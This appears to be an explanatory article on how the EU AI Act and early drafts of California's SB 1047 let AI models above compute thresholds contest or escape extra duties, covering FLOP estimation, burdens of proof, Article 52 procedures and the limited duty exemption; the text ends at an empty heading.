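# Rebuttable presumptions and exemptions for AI models above compute thresholds

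## What is a compute threshold, and why would a law let a model over it out again?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in law, above which an AI model is subject to extra duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers.

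The best-known compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. It is 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) above this threshold has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then has systemic-risk status, and its provider (the party answerable for it) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties for models above a compute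 threshold.

Both the EU Act and early versions of the California bill included an off-ramp, a legal way to remove or reduce the duties that apply to a model over the threshold. The case for including one depends on what the compute figure measures and how well.

### Counting the arithmetic

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes text split into word fragments called tokens and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process, regardless of how fast they are performed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these processors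 running at full speed.

For large language models a short formula gives a fair estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. Each connection in the network costs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the 2 becomes a 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

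6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just short of the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over.

The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Compute is harder to count for other designs. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses this difficulty. A provider can instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's worked examples took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors at half their peak speed, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that pace, 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 5.6 million processor-hours, or 10,000 processors running for a little over three weeks. The Commission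 accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, so the true figure for the 100-billion-parameter model above could be above or below the threshold.

Opinions also differ on which compute to count. The Commission wants the cumulative total, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic data, but not testing. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage. They found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. That figure dates from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the Commission's broader count suits current practice better. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

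### Why lawmakers use the number

Lawmakers use training compute to estimate how capable a model is. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The evidence for the link comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused.

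Timing matters at least as much. Capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, but a developer plans a large training run and books the processors months ahead. Recital 112 states that providers can know before training ends whether they will exceed the threshold. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, which gives a regulator time to ask questions while the model is still in training.

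Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. Training compute is easy to calculate, and it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They estimate the computing bill at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out staff. Training with less compute to stay under the threshold generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can often lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without weakening the model much. A cloud company can also, in principle, confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. That last advantage remains mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on figures the developers report themselves.

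*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a trade-off between thresholds based on risk, capabilities and compute. Regulators ultimately care about risk, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute is, and they are easier to assess than risk itself. Compute is the crudest of the three but the easiest to measure and forecast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

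### Where the number goes wrong

Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If, for illustration, each were 0.8 and nothing else linked compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

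Some models exceed the threshold because their training was inefficient. In the formula above, D counts tokens regardless of quality, so a page of spam adds as much to the total as a page of a physics textbook. A team with poor data or an outdated method can use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a mediocre model.

Others are specialised. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but they give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The same reasoning would apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, since only general-purpose models can have systemic-risk status. The harder case is a model that handles many tasks, and so is general-purpose, but performs most of them well below the level of the leading models.

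A law may also let a model out because newer ones have overtaken it. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says that the definition does not refer to a fixed level. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, however, stays the same until someone changes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. If the largest training runs keep growing at that rate, the largest run in two years will use about 19 times as much compute as the largest today. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the EU threshold.

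Errors in the other direction are more worrying for safety. *Beyond Training (2026)* recounts four techniques, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified, for building a model with frontier capabilities below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model;
- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending more computation when the model answers questions, which none of the existing regimes counts.

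Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That is enough for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to perform as one would expect at 10²⁵. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can also make a model more capable than its counted compute suggests, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large "parent". Both methods weaken the claim that a compute threshold is hard to get around.

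An off-ramp can release harmless models above the threshold, which lets lawmakers set the threshold low. Without an off-ramp, they have to choose between a low threshold that burdens many harmless models and a high one that misses more of the dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler argue for a similar approach, in which compute serves as an initial filter, closer study of the model determines its lasting duties, and developers can drop early precautions that prove unnecessary. An off-ramp does nothing about capable models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission has a separate power to give those models systemic-risk status whatever their compute.

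Lawmakers chose compute because capabilities are hard to measure, but deciding whether to exempt a model requires measuring them anyway. Where the main duty is to evaluate the model, a provider may have to do much of that evaluation to show that it should be exempt. An exemption is therefore most useful where the duties go well beyond testing or last for years.

### Presumptions and burdens of proof

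The EU threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, which is something the law treats as true once a certain fact is established, unless someone shows that it is false in the case at hand. For example, Section 641 of California's Evidence Code, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 641* (2026), presumes that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter was received. If a landlord mails notice of a rent increase and the tenant denies receiving it, the landlord can rely on proof of the address and the mailing, without a witness who saw the envelope arrive, until the tenant offers evidence that it didn't.

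Coming forward with evidence is called the burden of production. Justia's *Evidence Code Section 110* (2025) defines it as the obligation to introduce enough evidence to avoid losing the point outright. A tenant who offers no evidence loses the point, but one who testifies that the letter never came and shows that thieves emptied the building's mailboxes that week has met the burden.

What happens next depends on the kind of presumption. For the letter, the court now sets the presumption aside and weighs the evidence as in any other dispute. A California appeal court quoted this rule in a 1986 insurance case, *Bunner v. Imperial Ins. Co.*, excerpted on the legal research site Alexi. The approach's usual nickname, used in a treatise on vLex, is the "bursting bubble" theory. The federal rule in Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* follows the same approach by default.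 The burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the decision-maker, stays with the party who had it at the start, so if the landlord had it and the evidence is evenly balanced, the landlord loses.

Other presumptions do move that burden. California presumes that whoever holds the legal title to a property also owns its full benefit, and under Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009) a challenger can defeat this only with clear and convincing proof. Under Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 115*, the ordinary standard of proof, or how convincing the evidence must be, is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Clear and convincing proof is a higher standard than that, but a lower one than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is used in criminal trials.

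The European Commission does not follow California's rules of evidence, but the same distinctions apply. A provider might train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and find that it matches the leading models on half the test tasks but is far behind on the rest. If the provider has only a burden of production, these results may be enough to meet it, and the regulator must then let the model out unless it can prove that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the provider has the burden of persuasion, the same results are not enough to get the model out. Under a clear-and-convincing standard, even results somewhat in the provider's favour would not be enough.

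### Kinds of off-ramp

Laws also differ in who decides whether a model is let out and in what the developer must do until that is settled. Keeping the duties in force makes the developer of a harmless model pay for unnecessary compliance, while lifting them on the developer's word exposes the public to the risk of a mistaken claim until someone checks it. The European Commission's *Article 52* page contains both a rebuttal procedure and a later reassessment, and the Commission's guidelines add that filing arguments does not suspend a provider's duties. California's approach is to let developers certify their own exemption.

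| Kind of off-ramp | Who decides | When | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal before a regulator (EU, models over the line) | The European Commission | On arguments filed with the provider's notification, due within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that the model will cross it | Duties apply until the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments |
| Self-certified exemption (early SB 1047) | The developer | When the developer certifies the model; any outside check comes later | Most duties fall away at once |
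| Later reassessment (EU, models that the Commission has designated) | The European Commission, at the provider's request | At the earliest six months after designation, and six months after each refusal | The designation and its duties stand |
| Reduction written into the rule (for example, a higher threshold) | The legislature, or a body with power to amend the rule | When the rule changes, for every model it covers | The old rule applies |

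## How can a provider contest systemic-risk status under the EU AI Act?

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which general-purpose AI models have systemic-risk status. Article 52 sets out how a provider must notify the Commission of such a model and how it can contest that status. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's Article 52 page shows no change to this procedure.

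Article 52 has only six paragraphs, and most of the practical detail comes from the Commission's guidelines, which it published as a draft on 18 July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), formal adoption was to follow once the guidelines had been translated into all the EU languages. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), an entry on an Italian legal site, dates the adoption to November 2025. Paragraphs 33 to 47 of the July draft cover contests, designation and reassessment, but the numbering in the adopted version may differ slightly because one of the draft's examples is numbered as paragraph 21 by mistake.

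These guidelines introduced the procedure for contesting systemic-risk status. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission's preliminary approach had dealt with systemic-risk models only where another company modified one. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

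### From the threshold to the notification

Under Article 51(1), a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities (point (a)) or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a) (point (b)). Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is therefore only evidence for the legal test in point (a), which concerns capabilities.

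Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The provider usually knows before the model crosses it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the two weeks start as soon as the provider's estimate before the main training run is over the threshold. A provider with a lower estimate must keep counting compute during and after training, in case later work takes the total over it. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures (e.g. 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and explains how the provider reached it. A company that modifies another company's high-impact model heavily enough must also notify the Commission.

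*Recital 112*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives the reasons for this early notice. Notice lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, prepare for a release and start talking to the provider. This matters most for a model that the provider plans to release openly, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download it.

Under Article 52(2), the provider may file "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Providers often file the notification before training the model, so the Commission accepts forecasts, including benchmark scores predicted from the results of smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data, expected use of tools and anything else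 that affects its capabilities.

### Arguing that the model is not advanced enough

The guidelines allow a provider to make two arguments. The first is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to such capabilities, so a model without them cannot present systemic risks. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission assesses whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a test also found in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

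The European Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. This date matters when training takes months. If a provider notifies the Commission in January that its model should match the leading models of that month when it is released in July, its argument against systemic-risk status fails, even if the leading models are much more capable by July.

The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP starts with a stronger case than one trained with 8 × 10²⁵. Compute counts twice, first in creating the presumption and then as evidence for it. This works against providers that trained inefficiently, even though inefficient training is one of the better reasons for exempting a model. The extra compute they used means they need more evidence to show that the model is mediocre.

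### Arguing that an advanced model poses no systemic risk

The provider's second line of argument is that the model has high-impact capabilities but doesn't present systemic risks. The European Commission acknowledges that such cases may exist but gives no example. It also rules out the most obvious argument, that the provider has made the model safe or plans to. The Commission calls such safeguards mitigations, and they include training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and filtering its answers.

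The Commission's reason is that a model with safeguards still poses risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duties under Article 55, but they do not remove those duties. This position is sound because the duties exist partly to make sure that safeguards work, and a provider exempted because of its safeguards would no longer have to show that they work. If the model is open, users may also be able to remove the safeguards.

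Yet the wording of the Act fits the second line of argument better than the first. Article 52(2) lets the provider of a model that has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a), argue that the model poses no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement". The Commission reaches the first line of argument only indirectly, through the definition of systemic risk. Recital 112 also differs slightly from Article 51(2) because it attaches the presumption to systemic-risk status rather than to capabilities. The legislators therefore seem to have expected that a model could be among the most advanced and still deserve an exemption.

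The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) suggests what a provider might argue. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model and supply it to users.

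A provider could first argue that few people in the EU use its model, for example because it sells the model only to a dozen engineering firms. But under the definition, either reach or harm can suffice, so a small customer base does not help if the model could foreseeably enable a serious attack. The Commission might also regard restricted sales as a mitigation, since the provider could start selling to everyone the following month.

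A provider could also argue that its model's strengths are harmless. For example, a model might match the leaders at translation, summarising and questions about literature in forty languages, but be unable to write code or reason about laboratory work. Its provider could argue that it would be of little use to someone planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. However, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks the rules cover, and a model that writes fluently in forty languages could be useful for large-scale manipulation.

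In this example, it is also unclear what counts as a mitigation. If the provider deliberately left dangerous biology out of the training data, it could call the missing knowledge a characteristic of the model, while the Commission could call the omission a safeguard. The most workable distinction is between a capability the model lacks and one it has but the provider has suppressed. The guidelines partly support this distinction by listing data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities. But a provider whose model lacks important capabilities can usually make that point under the first line of argument, without conceding that the model is among the most advanced.

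A provider might instead argue that its model adds no risk because equally capable models are already available. This is hard to argue because the definition of high-impact capabilities includes models that only match the most advanced ones. It is also hard to argue that the risk cannot spread to other businesses, because general-purpose AI models are defined as models that developers can build into a variety of other systems.

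Excluding mitigations therefore leaves few grounds for the second line of argument. It might suit an unusual model with frontier-level skills in a few harmless areas, but most providers with a plausible case would do better to argue that their model is not among the most advanced.

### The Commission's decision

The European Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material. The Commission bases these rights on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration.

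Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the European Commission's decision on a contest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, does not set one either, because it covers only the Commission's own evaluations of models and its proceedings for fines. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but no rule sets a minimum time for answering a draft rejection under Article 52. The regulation also describes how the Commission can get access to a model for testing, including to its weights (the trained parameters), but Article 52 does not require the Commission to test a model before deciding on a contest.

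Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's duties, so a slow decision prolongs the burden on a provider with a good case. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If it accepts them, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. The guidelines provide no compensation for complying in the meantime, even if the model never had high-impact capabilities.

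After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if there is, or will be, a substantial change in the facts behind the decision, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection, and it keeps its separate power to designate the model.

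The duty to notify again matters because developers often improve a model after its main training run. The Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after that run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose the Commission accepts that a model will be well behind the leading models at programming, and the provider later uses reinforcement learning to bring it level with them. The provider cannot treat the improved version as a new model and must tell the Commission about the change.

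### An example from plan to decision

Suppose a provider plans a training run of 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 4,000 Nvidia H100 processors running at half their peak speed. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million processor-hours, or about 58 days, and the whole run takes about 117 days. The law does not set a date for the Commission's decision, so the date in the table is an assumption.

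| Date | Event | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The provider settles its plan and estimates the total compute | The two weeks for notification begin |
| 25 January | The provider notifies the Commission and files its arguments, supported by forecasts | It has met the deadline |
| 1 March | The main training run begins | The provider keeps track of the compute used |
| 28 April | The running total passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties begin unless the Commission has already accepted the arguments |
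| 18 June | The Commission announces its decision | An acceptance ends the duties that day; a rejection leaves them in place |
| 25 June | The training run ends | The provider can test the finished model |

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments on 18 June, the provider will have had systemic-risk duties for 51 days. If it accepts them before 28 April, the provider may avoid the duties altogether. Early notification can therefore benefit the provider as well as the regulator, because it gives the Commission about three months to decide before 28 April.

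The guidelines leave some doubt about the weeks before 28 April. The European Commission states that the duties apply as soon as a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and a model is presumed to meet it once its compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Commission also wants providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which in its view begins with the main training run. A careful provider would start its risk assessment on 1 March, in case the Commission rejects its arguments.

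The finished model becomes available for testing a week after the decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments and the model then turns out to be much weaker than expected, the provider has better evidence than it had in January but no second opportunity under Article 52 to present its case.

### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 52(4), either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel. The panel consists of 60 independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. The Brussels Times reported that the panel had held its first meeting before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

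The Commission bases such a designation on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, and number of business and individual users. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

The Commission has a separate power under Article 52(1) to designate a model when its provider failed to give a required notification. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the provider may also face a fine.

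The provider of a model designated under Article 52(4) can ask the Commission for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, so the provider cannot repeat an argument that was available at the start. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

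Even then, the provider has no right to a full reassessment. Under Article 52(5), the Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess the model. The second six-month wait starts from a decision that follows a reassessment. Article 52 does not specify how long a provider must wait if the Commission declines to reassess.

### Models that newer ones overtake

Providers can request reassessment under Article 52(5) only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). There is no equivalent procedure for a model that has systemic-risk status because of the compute presumption. Its provider can present arguments with the notification, but newer models may not overtake it until years later. A provider that failed to notify cannot request reassessment either, because the Commission designates its model under Article 52(1).

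This can lead to different treatment for very similar models. Suppose one model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Commission designates it because it performs as well as the leading models. Another performs equally well but was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has the status by presumption. Two years later, both are far behind the leading models. Only the first model's provider has a procedure for requesting a reassessment, although the two models pose much the same risk.

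The second provider might argue that it doesn't need a procedure. The model's status under Article 51(1)(a) depends on high-impact capabilities, and the level for these is not fixed. On that reading, a model loses the status once it no longer matches the most advanced models. However, its training compute never falls, so the presumption remains. The Commission also compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A provider that stopped complying based on its own reading would risk a fine. The provider could ask the Commission to confirm that the status had ended, but nothing in Article 52 obliges the Commission to answer.

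A new notification is not an easy solution either, because later versions that the provider develops from the same main training run count as the same model. The provider would have to start a new training run or wait for the Commission to raise the threshold for all models.

Some models will get a more favourable comparison because they cross the threshold later. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, it does not have to notify the Commission under the compute presumption. If it trains the model further in 2028 and the total passes 10²⁵, the Commission will compare the model with the leading models of 2028. The Commission would have compared an equally capable model that crossed the threshold in 2026 with the leading models of 2026.

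The transition rules may have a similar effect. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If that period also covers notification, the provider of a model released in early 2025 could wait until summer 2027 to notify and then argue that much better models exist.

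The lack of an exit for models above the threshold that have since been overtaken looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and it lets providers of designated models request reassessment. If lawmakers wanted the status to be permanent for models above the threshold, they did not make this clear. One argument for permanence is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not lose that ability when a better model appears. The Commission could narrow the gap by agreeing to consider new evidence from any provider whose model has the status.

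### What has happened so far

Providers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Providers file notifications and requests for reassessment through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic-risk status and keep it up to date. As of December 2026, the public record contains no official list, no challenge by a provider to the status, no Commission decision on such a challenge, and no request for reassessment.

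This does not prove that nobody has tried, because filings are confidential and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on contests. Even a complete list of systemic-risk models would not reveal successful contests, because it would omit both the models whose contests the Commission accepted and those that never crossed the threshold.

The leading developers also have little reason to contest the status of their best models, since they would have to argue that these were well behind their competitors' models. Many have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report on the Arabic-language news site Arab 48.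 A company with a mid-ranking model just above the threshold is more likely to contest that model's status.

The Commission's first known use of its enforcement powers was a set of information requests in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August. The earlier date fits the other evidence better, since Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE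 réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, including external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another covered copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the recipients. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of which providers have such models, although there is no public list.

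Arab 48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. The requests did not mean that any of the companies had broken the rules.

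## How did California's limited duty exemption work, and why was it dropped?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's bill record, *CA SB1047*. The bill applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to secure them, test them, and keep people from using them to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Until June 2024, the bill also exempted developers from most of these duties if they certified to the state that their covered model lacked such hazardous capabilities.

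The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the last official text to include the limited duty exemption. Unlike a provider in the EU, a developer would have decided for itself whether its model qualified and answered for any mistake later.

Nobody ever used the exemption, because the bill never became law. No model of the time would have needed it either, since the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold's training compute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2024 analysis of the bill. The only evidence of how the exemption would have worked is its text and how the bill's supporters and opponents interpreted it.

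### The drafts of 2024

By 20 March, the bill required every developer of a covered model to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 analysis of the bill placed this determination at the core of the developer's obligations. The California Legislature's 8 April text kept the requirement and the test.

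Amendments of 16 April replaced the name with "limited duty exemption". The amendments also changed "require" to "authorize" in the California Legislature's summary of the bill, so a developer could choose whether to assess its model before training.

In a letter of 8 May, ten opposing business groups, including the Software and Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), called the change "a distinction without a difference". They were mostly right, because the exemption had the same definition as the old determination, and a developer that could not claim it had the same duties as before. The only real gain was that a developer willing to accept the duties could now skip the assessment before training.

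The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The Assembly's amendments of 5 June then changed the test to require a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The amendments added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

The new wording was easier to satisfy. Suppose a developer's tests leave it 97 per cent confident that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Under the old wording, the developer would have had to argue that it had reasonably excluded the remaining 3 per cent possibility. Under the new wording, it could concede that possibility and argue that its assurance was still reasonable. The drafters defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not, so it was unclear how much confidence was enough.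 They also left "reasonable margin for safety" undefined, which the business groups had complained about in May.

The same amendments reduced the number of models that would need an exemption. A model was now covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The amendments also removed a second test, which had covered models expected to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with 10²⁶ operations.

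The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June and proposed amendments that removed the exemption. The exemption was never restored, and Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill later that year.

### Claiming the exemption before training

Under the 5 June text, a developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing its planned model with a reference model, which had to be one of the following:

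- a model that was not covered by the bill and manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities;
- another model that already had a limited duty exemption.

The planned model could have no greater general capability than the reference model and had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks. The developer also had to consider good industry practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created. The developer then had to send the Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its claim.

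Suppose developer A trains the most capable model so far, using 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Without a suitable reference model, A must comply with the duties during training. A then tests the model and finds no hazardous capability, so the model becomes exempt. Developer B is planning a less capable model that will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations. B can use A's model as its reference and start training without most of the duties. Only frontier developers would have had to make the case for an exemption from scratch, because others could have relied on a competitor's work.

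This arrangement also passed on mistakes. If A's tests had missed a dangerous capability, B's model might have had it too. The bill had no rule for what happened to B's exemption if A's failed.

The benchmark condition was stricter than it looks, because scores vary by chance. Suppose there are 20 relevant benchmarks, and a model weaker than the reference model has a 95 per cent chance of scoring lower on each, independently of the others. Its chance of scoring lower on all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Before the model existed, its developer had to predict that it would score lower on every benchmark and sign that prediction under penalty of perjury.

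It was also unclear which benchmarks counted. The exemption referred to those relevant under subdivision (f), which defined a covered model. That definition had mentioned benchmarks only in an alternative criterion, which the drafters deleted on 5 June without changing the exemption's reference. The Frontier Model Division could have clarified this later, since the bill gave it until 1 July 2026 to issue guidance on benchmarks for the exemption.

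### Claiming it after testing

A developer without an exemption could still train its model if it met the full duties. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety and security protocol. It could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. After training, the developer had to test whether the model qualified for an exemption.

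The protocol had to identify in advance which tests and results would be enough. It also had to explain how the tests dealt with:

- fine-tuning and other changes by outside experts trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities;
- later modifications, such as connecting the model to tools or removing its safeguards;
- the margin for safety;
- the use of the model to create another model with hazardous capabilities.

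The description had to be detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. These rules made it harder for a developer to pick a pass mark after seeing the scores, although it could amend the protocol if it sent the Division the new version within ten business days.

After testing, the developer certified its conclusion, reasons, methods and results. The 8 April text applied the penalty of perjury only to the certification made before training. The Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested that Wiener make the certification procedures consistent, and by 5 June the penalty applied to both certifications.

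The deadline for this certificate was awkwardly worded, but it seems to have been 90 days after the developer reached its conclusion or 30 days after it released the model, whichever came first. A developer could therefore have released a model up to 30 days before the Division saw the test results.

The Division had no power to reject either kind of certificate. Its role was to review the certificates annually, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Only the Attorney General could sue a developer, and the penalties depended on the cost of the computing used in training.

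### What the developer of an exempt model still had to do

The developer of an exempt model did not need the protocol, the shutdown capability, the safeguards before release or the annual certificate of compliance. It still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically re-evaluate its safeguards and the model's capabilities. If it sold access to the model, it also had to publish its prices and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers. The Assembly committee slightly overstated the exemption when it described exempt models as free of all the bill's later requirements.

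The re-evaluation would have involved little work, because it covered the policies and protections the developer had put in place under the same section of the bill. A developer exempt from the start might have had none.

The reporting duty was narrower for exempt models too. The theft or leak of an exempt model's weights did not count as an incident. Two of the types that did count involved the use of a hazardous capability, which an exempt model was supposed to lack. The duty therefore mattered mainly when the exemption was wrong. If an exempt model did help someone carry out an attack, its developer would have had three days to report it.

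### When the developer was wrong

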